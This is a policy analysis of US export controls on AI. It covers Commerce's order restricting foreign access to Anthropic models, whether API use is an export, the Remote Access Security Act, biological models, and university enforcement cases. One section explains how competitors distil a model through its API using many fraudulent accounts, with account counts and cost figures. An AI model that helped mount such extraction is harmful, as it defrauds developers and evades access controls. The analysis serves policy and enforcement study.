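Read literally, the first letter might have let Anthropic comply without shutting anything down. Its published passage requires a licence to export "the Mythos or Fable models". If answering questions from a server in the United States exports nothing, Anthropic could have kept the weights at home and gone on serving foreigners. Relying on that argument would have been reckless given the possible criminal penalties, and the 26 June letter removed most of the doubt that Commerce counted access as export. In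 it, Lutnick wrote that safeguards were in place for certain partners "to access" Mythos 5, and that Anthropic therefore no longer needed a licence to export it to them.

Commerce's best argument is that a model's answer can be an export if it contains controlled technology, a reading that BIS's 2014 opinion left open. The control list covers some technology for developing "intrusion software", which includes hacking tools. If Mythos sent a user abroad a working method for building such a tool, Anthropic could have exported controlled technology. The same reasoning applies to a foreign engineer who reads the answer in California.

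This argument justifies much less than Commerce ordered. It treats particular answers as exports, which a developer can try to block with classifiers, but a Canadian lawyer's request to shorten a contract would still not be an export of the model. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS may have been concerned with the models' offensive output. If so, an order about that output would have had a firmer basis and done less damage.

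Another EAR provision, section 744.6, fits a service better. It restricts help with weapons and also the "support" that Americans give to military-intelligence users in countries such as China. BIS can send is-informed letters under this section. Such a letter could have required Anthropic to get a licence before knowingly serving those users, without anyone having to decide whether a model had crossed a border. The letter could not easily have covered every foreigner, which may be why Commerce did not use this provision.

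In November BIS dealt with remote access to chips by requiring licences for the hardware (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, 2026). If BIS were confident that using an item over a network counts as exporting it, it could have required licences for the use itself. The choice to license hardware is only weak evidence about the law, because officials outside BIS directed the drafting and may have had other reasons.

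### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the order would have cut them off even if Anthropic had kept Fable 5 running for Americans. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion asked the court to set the order aside and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It also planned to ask for an interim order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that the complaint argued Commerce had exceeded its powers under laws including the 2018 Act.

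Legion would have had a difficult case because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge regulators. Legion would have had to show that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution, not just that the order was unreasonable or that Commerce should have consulted the public. Its best chance was therefore the API question, since Commerce has no power under the 2018 Act to license something that isn't an export.

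Legion dropped its lawsuit after Commerce lifted the order, so no judge ruled on the challenge (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had told Bloomberg that he sued because the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). The government could still do so, and Commerce has kept the option of imposing such an order on Anthropic again.

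Anthropic did not sue over the order, although it was already fighting the administration in court over a Pentagon decision to blacklist it. It objected publicly, complied and negotiated, and its models were available again in less time than most courts take to hear a full case. The next company to receive such a letter will probably also negotiate rather than sue, so BIS may be able to keep claiming this power without having to defend it in court.

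### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would settle much of the argument by adding remote access to the activities that BIS may regulate under the 2018 Act, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. BIS could then issue licences and impose penalties for remote access. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) gives the core of the definition as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item subject to US jurisdiction.

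Representative Mike Lawler brought the Remote Access Security Act to the House floor on 12 January 2026 under a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). It passed 369 to 22 (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). Four senators, two from each party, had introduced a version in December 2025, and the Senate sent it to its Banking Committee (U.S. Senate's *S. 3519* (2025)). The House bill reached the Senate on 13 January, and Congress Docket listed no later action in June.

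The Remote Access Security Act may not pass in this Congress, which ends in early January 2027. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export control bills to the annual defence package. All three concern chips and chipmaking equipment, and the Act is not among them. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

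Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacks the power it claimed in June, because Congress would not need to grant a power that BIS already had. But courts usually give little weight to bills that have not become law, and members of Congress may vote for a bill just to remove doubt. Crowell & Moring makes a stronger argument, which is that cloud companies have spent nearly twenty years building their compliance systems around BIS's existing position.

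Even if the bill passed, BIS would have to write a rule for models, since the November rule covers only chips, and it would have to find the foreign users. Another bill addresses the second problem more directly. The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced on 26 June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). A provider that noticed a suspicious customer training a large model could then tell Commerce without breaking privacy law.

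### Distillation

A competitor can gain some of a model's ability without its weights by *distilling* it, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. The competitor sends the stronger model a large set of prompts, such as programming problems, through its API, then trains its own model to predict the answers word by word. With enough examples, the second model learns to solve similar problems in a similar way.

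In the original form of distillation, the developer owns both models and trains the smaller one on the probabilities that the larger one gives to every possible next word. An API customer normally sees only the words, so it learns less from each answer and needs more of them. It also learns mostly about the tasks it asked about, and it needs a reasonably good model and a supply of chips to begin with. Distillation therefore helps a customer catch up on particular skills, whereas a thief with the weights gets everything the model can do.

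Companies that complain about distillation describe many small accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a month or two. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens each and cost $25 per million tokens, they would have cost about $400,000 in total. The text would take up around 64 gigabytes, less than the weights of many models that are free to download.

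The accusation came from a company with a commercial interest in it, and outsiders cannot see the accounts. The accusation also does not establish how much the three developers gained. Moonshot makes Kimi, one of the models that Anthropic later found could match Fable 5 on Amazon's tasks, but Moonshot might have reached that level without copying anybody.

Export rules fit distillation poorly because it transfers no weights and, under BIS's opinions, no software. The model's answers would be controlled only if they contained controlled technology, which a solved programming exercise normally does not. Trade-secret law has a similar gap, because a company cannot easily call an answer secret after selling it to a customer. That leaves the developer's contract terms, which usually forbid customers to train competing models on the output. A developer can close the accounts and sue, but a lawsuit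 against someone using a false name in another country is unlikely to succeed.

The US government has responded to distillation mainly with warnings. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote to federal agencies that foreign organisations, mostly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised to share information with the companies and to consider ways to hold those responsible accountable. Limits on chips help indirectly, because they make it harder for a Chinese company to train the distilled model. If the single-source account of the June order is right, it was also partly a response to distillation. It would have been a crude one, because it could not recover answers already saved and left every other developer's API open.

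If Commerce was right in June that API use is an export, BIS could act against distillers directly. A listed Chinese company that used an American model under a false name would be receiving an unlicensed export, and BIS could charge it with causing a violation. But the American developer would be the exporter, and would be strictly liable even though the customer had deceived it. BIS could choose not to fine the developer, but unless it promised this in advance, a developer that found 24,000 false accounts would have a reason to close them quietly instead of reporting them.

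## Biological models and university laboratories

Anthropic could obey Commerce's order in one evening because its customers held no copies of the weights. Developers of many biological AI models could not do the same, because they have already posted the weights on public websites. Many of them work at universities and non-profit institutes, which BIS has dealt with mainly over physical shipments.

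### What biological models do

A biological model learns to predict DNA or protein sequences much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word of a text. Scientists write DNA in an alphabet of four letters and proteins in an alphabet of about twenty. A model trained on enough natural sequences learns which patterns are common and which changes evolution tends to remove. Researchers use such models to judge whether a mutation in a patient's gene is likely to be harmful, or to design candidate proteins for medicine and industry, which they must then make and test.

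The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Palo Alto, built the DNA model Evo 2 with Nvidia and scientists at several Californian universities, and released it in February 2025. EvolutionaryScale, a New York company founded by former Meta researchers, announced the protein model ESM3 in June 2024 and used it to design a fluorescent protein quite unlike any known natural one.

| | Evo 2 | ESM3 |
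|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion and 40 billion (main versions) | 1.4, 7 and 98 billion |
| Training data | DNA from about 128,000 genomes | 2.78 billion natural proteins |
| Operations to train the largest version | about 2 × 10^24 | about 10^24 |
| Weights published | All versions, with the code and training data | The smallest version, for non-commercial use |
| Held back | Nothing, but the training data left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants | The two larger versions, which customers use through an API; the public version's training data left out viruses and toxins |

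Excluding data on a subject from training makes a model less useful for work on that subject. But once a developer has published the weights, it can't control what other people train them on.

### Why BIS cannot reach most of these weights

Arc attached almost no conditions to Evo 2, so the weights count as published and fall outside the EAR. The public version of ESM3 has a licence that limits commercial use. That might give BIS a slightly better argument that the release was not free of restrictions, but BIS has never tested that argument.

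4E091 would not have changed this. Its threshold of 10^26 operations was about fifty times what Arc used to train Evo 2 and nearly a hundred times what EvolutionaryScale used for ESM3. The entry therefore did not cover the private 98-billion-parameter version of ESM3 either, and the company could have e-mailed it to most countries without a licence.

University laboratories have a further exemption, for *fundamental research*. According to a 2022 GAO report, the EAR define this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Information from such research that the researchers intend to publish is not subject to the EAR. If a university group trains a model and plans to post it, the weights may therefore be outside BIS's jurisdiction for months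 before the group posts them. During that time a foreign student could take the unfinished weights home on a drive without violating the EAR.

A group probably loses the publication exemption when it decides its model is too dangerous to publish. It then has to determine which of its members and partners may have a copy, a duty that a less careful group avoids by posting everything.

### If the weights were private and needed a licence

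Section 744.4 fits biological models best among the end-use rules that BIS can still apply to private weights. It requires a licence for any item that the exporter knows someone will use for chemical or biological weapons. That knowledge is hard to prove when the weights have thousands of harmless uses.

A new entry on the control list would remove that difficulty. BIS set a partial precedent in 2021, when it began controlling certain software for machines that make DNA.

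BIS would first have to define which models it meant. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the order's threshold for general models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. At the chip prices and speeds assumed above for 4E091, a training run of 10^23 operations would cost about $140,000, which one research grant could cover. Even Evo 2 would have cost only about $3 million, though the real figure was probably higher because training rarely runs so smoothly.

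Unlike 4E091, a biological entry with a low threshold would cover university departments, institutes and small start-ups. Their number would grow as chips became cheaper, and a few agents could not get to know them all.

Some developers might share private weights only with recognised academics, as Meta tried to do with LLaMA. A case in BIS special agent Wong's (2025) slides for universities suggests how that could fail. From 2016 to 2023 a Florida man, Pen Yu, bought biochemicals from a Massachusetts supplier by claiming to belong to a laboratory at a large Florida university. A salesman at the supplier helped him in return for gift cards. A stockroom worker at the university gave him the parcels, and he sent the contents to China with false export documents. Yu and the salesman pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy in 2024.

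Another of Wong's slides appears to describe the same scheme. The participants placed orders using the e-mail addresses of former university staff, and paid students to place orders using their own. The supplier found out when its managers tried to contact the professors named on the orders. It then reported the salesman to the Justice Department, which brought in BIS.

A developer that checks for a university e-mail address would be relying on the same evidence that fooled the supplier. It would also lack the years of repeat orders that gave the supplier a chance to notice the deception.

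### Princeton's parcels

BIS's two most recent well-known cases against universities both concern biological samples. The *Order Relating to Princeton University*, signed on 1 February 2021, describes the older case. Between November 2013 and March 2018, Princeton sent 37 parcels to research institutions abroad without licences, 26 containing strains of an animal pathogen and 11 containing genetic elements from it. The parcels went to 15 countries, most often Belgium and Canada, and one went to China. The samples needed a licence for every destination and were worth about $27,000 in total.

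Princeton found the problem itself during a training session it held on export rules in 2018, then reported it to BIS (The Daily Princetonian, 2021). Nobody in government seems to have noticed in more than four years. This is unsurprising, because small parcels between respected laboratories look normal, and a scientist who does not know that a sample needs a licence won't mention a licence on the paperwork.

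The case was easy to prove once Princeton had come forward. BIS's schedule lists the date, classification and destination of each parcel, presumably from the university's shipping records. Princeton settled nearly three years after the last shipment, without admitting or denying the charges.

Princeton paid $54,000, twice the value of the samples. This was less than half of one per cent of the legal maximum, which was $307,922 for each violation, or about $11.4 million in total. BIS also required an outside audit, an internal audit and two reports on improvements, and could have banned the university from exporting for a year if it had not delivered them. Princeton had to send BIS the air waybills (the forms that travel with air freight) for any problem the audits found. These conditions probably did more than the fine to prevent further mistakes. Copying a weights file creates no waybill,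 so an auditor looking for improper copies could not ask for one.

### Indiana's fruit flies

Indiana University runs a stock centre in Bloomington that supplies fruit flies to laboratories around the world. Some of its flies carried a gene for one part of a toxin that BIS controls. BIS (2024) accepts that the genes were not toxins by themselves and never endangered public health. But the control list covers such genetic material, so exporting the flies required a licence. The centre made 42 shipments to 16 countries without one.

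JD Supra adds that the shipments went to 30 institutions between November 2017 and April 2021, that none of the recipients was on the Entity List, and that the flies were worth less than $600 in total, or under $15 a shipment. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Department of Commerce Issues Administrative Penalty on Indiana University*, the university's own export control office found the shipments, and the university reported them and admitted the conduct.

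BIS could have fined the university up to about $15.3 million but imposed no fine. In June 2024, a little over three years after the last shipment, it settled the case with a suspended one-year ban on exporting certain types of items. The university also had to train its administrators and give two presentations on what had gone wrong, one to the directors of other stock centres and one to export officers at other universities.

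John Sonderman, who ran BIS's Office of Export Enforcement, called the settlement "a direct result" of the office's engagement with universities. He may be right that outreach made Indiana more willing to report, but it's harder to credit BIS with finding the shipments. Agents and lawyers also spent part of three years on harmless flies worth $600. The sanction was still sensible, because BIS wanted other universities to report their own violations and a large fine would have discouraged them.

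BIS has also acted against a university over items that were not on the control list. In its *Order Relating to University of Massachusetts at Lowell*, BIS charged the university with two violations for sending atmospheric research equipment to Pakistan's space agency, which was on the Entity List. BIS set a penalty of $100,000 in 2013 and suspended all of it. BIS could act on the same legal basis today against a laboratory that sent private weights to a Chinese university on the Entity List.

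### No penalty for releasing biological knowledge

BIS does not appear to have publicly penalised anyone for an intangible release of biological technology, whether by e-mail, download or conversation, but it has punished such releases in other fields. In 2014 the Californian equipment maker Intevac paid $115,000, partly because it had given a Russian engineer access to a server holding controlled drawings. The best-known university case came under the State Department's arms rules. In 2009 a judge sentenced John Reece Roth, a physicist at the University of Tennessee, to four years in prison for sharing data from an Air Force drone project with Chinese and Iranian graduate students. The university's export officer had warned him that the work was controlled, which helped prosecutors prove he acted wilfully.

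Universities do report some releases of this kind. BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Compliance Note* (2024) summarises what academic institutions had disclosed over ten years:

| Type of violation | Disclosures |
|---|---|
| Sending chemicals, microorganisms or toxins without a licence | at least 12 |
| Sending items to organisations on the Entity List | at least 9 |
| Deemed exports to foreign staff or students | at least 9 |
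| Missing or wrong export filings | 6 |
| Poor export records | 3 |
| Misuse of the exception for temporary exports | 2 |

BIS names electronics, telecommunications and information systems, and aerospace as the fields of the deemed exports, but does not name biology. Four of the nine cases involved Iranian nationals.

The table adds up to about 41 disclosures in ten years, or four a year nationwide, if none appears twice. Because 292 American universities each spend more than $15 million a year on research, it seems likely that most mistakes go unnoticed, though some laboratories may never break the rules. Biological mistakes come to light mainly when they involve a physical sample, because a parcel leaves paperwork that an export officer can read years later, while a file on a shared drive usually does not.

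There may also have been few unlawful releases to punish, because most biological research is fundamental research that scientists intend to publish.

### What auditors found at universities

Commerce's inspector general warned in 2004 that the deemed export rules might not stop sensitive technology from reaching foreigners in the United States, and recommended tightening them. In 2005 BIS asked for comments on several changes, including one that would have judged people by their country of birth as well as their citizenship. Universities objected strongly, and BIS withdrew that change in 2006.

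GAO reviewed 13 universities that same year and urged the agencies to assess the risk properly. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations* (2006) pointed out that the auditors found no violations. This is only mildly reassuring, because GAO set out to describe the universities' research and compliance steps, and that kind of review would be unlikely to reveal an improper copy.

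A second study, by GAO in 2020, covered nine universities. Most had robust practices in four areas, according to Arnold & Porter's *Export Control Compliance at University* (2020). But they struggled with risk assessments, training, compliance manuals and internal audits, according to Radical Compliance's *Report Flags Higher Ed, Deemed-Export Issues*. These tasks would reveal mistakes nobody had reported. GAO also faulted Commerce and State for guidance that did not address the problems most relevant to universities.

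The 2022 report found that BIS had no list of risk factors for deciding which universities to visit. It left the choice to its field offices, where some officials said they lacked the analysts and tools to make it. BIS agents made 68 visits to universities from fiscal 2016 to 2020, compared with 186 by Immigration and Customs Enforcement agents. Even if each BIS visit had been to a different university, the agency would have reached less than a quarter of the 292 larger research universities in those five years.

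According to GAO, BIS has since acted on all three recommendations the report made to it. In 2022 it selected 20 priority universities and assigned a named agent to each, and since September 2024 it has reviewed its risk factors every year. These changes are a real improvement, but a list of universities would leave out an independent institute such as Arc. Officials from several agencies also told the auditors they believed that foreign governments mainly target university research that export controls do not cover, and BIS agents cannot restrict that research.

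### A laboratory and an AI company compared

A large AI company has commercial reasons to record who opens its weights, but a university group usually keeps its models on a shared computing cluster where every member of the group can read them, often including visitors and partners at other institutions. The cluster's administrators tend to log who signed in and which programs ran, but seldom log who read which file. Students also copy models to their own laptops to work at home. These practices aren't careless by the field's standards, since the group expects to publish the model anyway. But if the group later decided to withhold the weights, it could not reliably identify who already had them.

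Some universities in BIS's summary had kept incomplete export records or none. A laboratory that cannot document the parcels it ships is unlikely to have a record of who accessed its files.

Compliance staff are also spread more thinly. A university's export office may handle microscopes, foreign travel, sanctions and visiting scholars for thousands of researchers. It has little power over professors, who choose the projects, hire the students and may see the office as an obstacle. Indiana's office did its job well, but it could examine physical shipments. To do the same for weights, it would need to know that a group had trained a model and did not mean to publish it, and where the copies were.

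A university that does notice a violation probably has more reason than a company to report it, because universities have no share price to protect and depend on federal research money. BIS treats universities leniently, as the Indiana case shows. In January 2024 it also confirmed a fast track for disclosures of minor violations, such as those from a good-faith misreading of the rules. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Announces Further Updates to OEE's Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process for Minor Violations* (2024) describes the changes as intended for academia as well as industry.

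A researcher who breaks the rules by mistake may be reluctant to report it. In 2018 the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a programme against trade-secret theft and espionage, and ended it in 2022. Critics told GAO or wrote publicly that the department had overstated the threat from the academics it indicted, most of whom it charged with making false statements or failing to disclose ties to China, not with theft. Members of Congress and Asian-American groups worried about ethnic profiling. A Chinese postdoctoral researcher who remembers that period may decide not to tell the export office that she took a copy of a model to a conference in Shanghai. BIS relies on researchers to report such mistakes even more at universities than at companies, because universities keep much worse logs.

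### Controlling release or controlling copies

Some proposals for biological models would be easier to enforce than an export licence. In *Science* in 2024, the legal scholar Doni Bloomfield and colleagues argued that governments should require developers to test the most capable biological models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Scientists release models publicly and under their own names, so an official could find a breach by reading the literature instead of tracking down a secret copy. However, a laboratory in another country could publish an equally good model without any test.

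BIS could not run such a scheme under its present rules, because the EAR do not restrict publication. It would need an exception like the one for computer files used to make guns, and an exception for biological research would be far more contentious.

Many scientists who design proteins would put the control on synthetic DNA instead of on models. In 2024, more than a hundred signed a public statement that the benefits of current tools far outweigh the risks, and promised to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. They have a good case on enforcement, because a DNA order leaves records of the customer, price, delivery address and parcel that BIS and its partners know how to use. A stolen or published model would also matter less if the person who had it could not get the DNA. But screening has depended largely on suppliers' own commitments, and a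 buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

Critics have long objected that strict rules on foreign students would disrupt research, but such rules could also make a control less effective. If BIS listed biological weights at a low threshold, a laboratory with a private model might need a licence for each student from certain countries before the student could open the file. The laboratory could most easily avoid the paperwork by posting the weights online, which would end BIS's jurisdiction over them.
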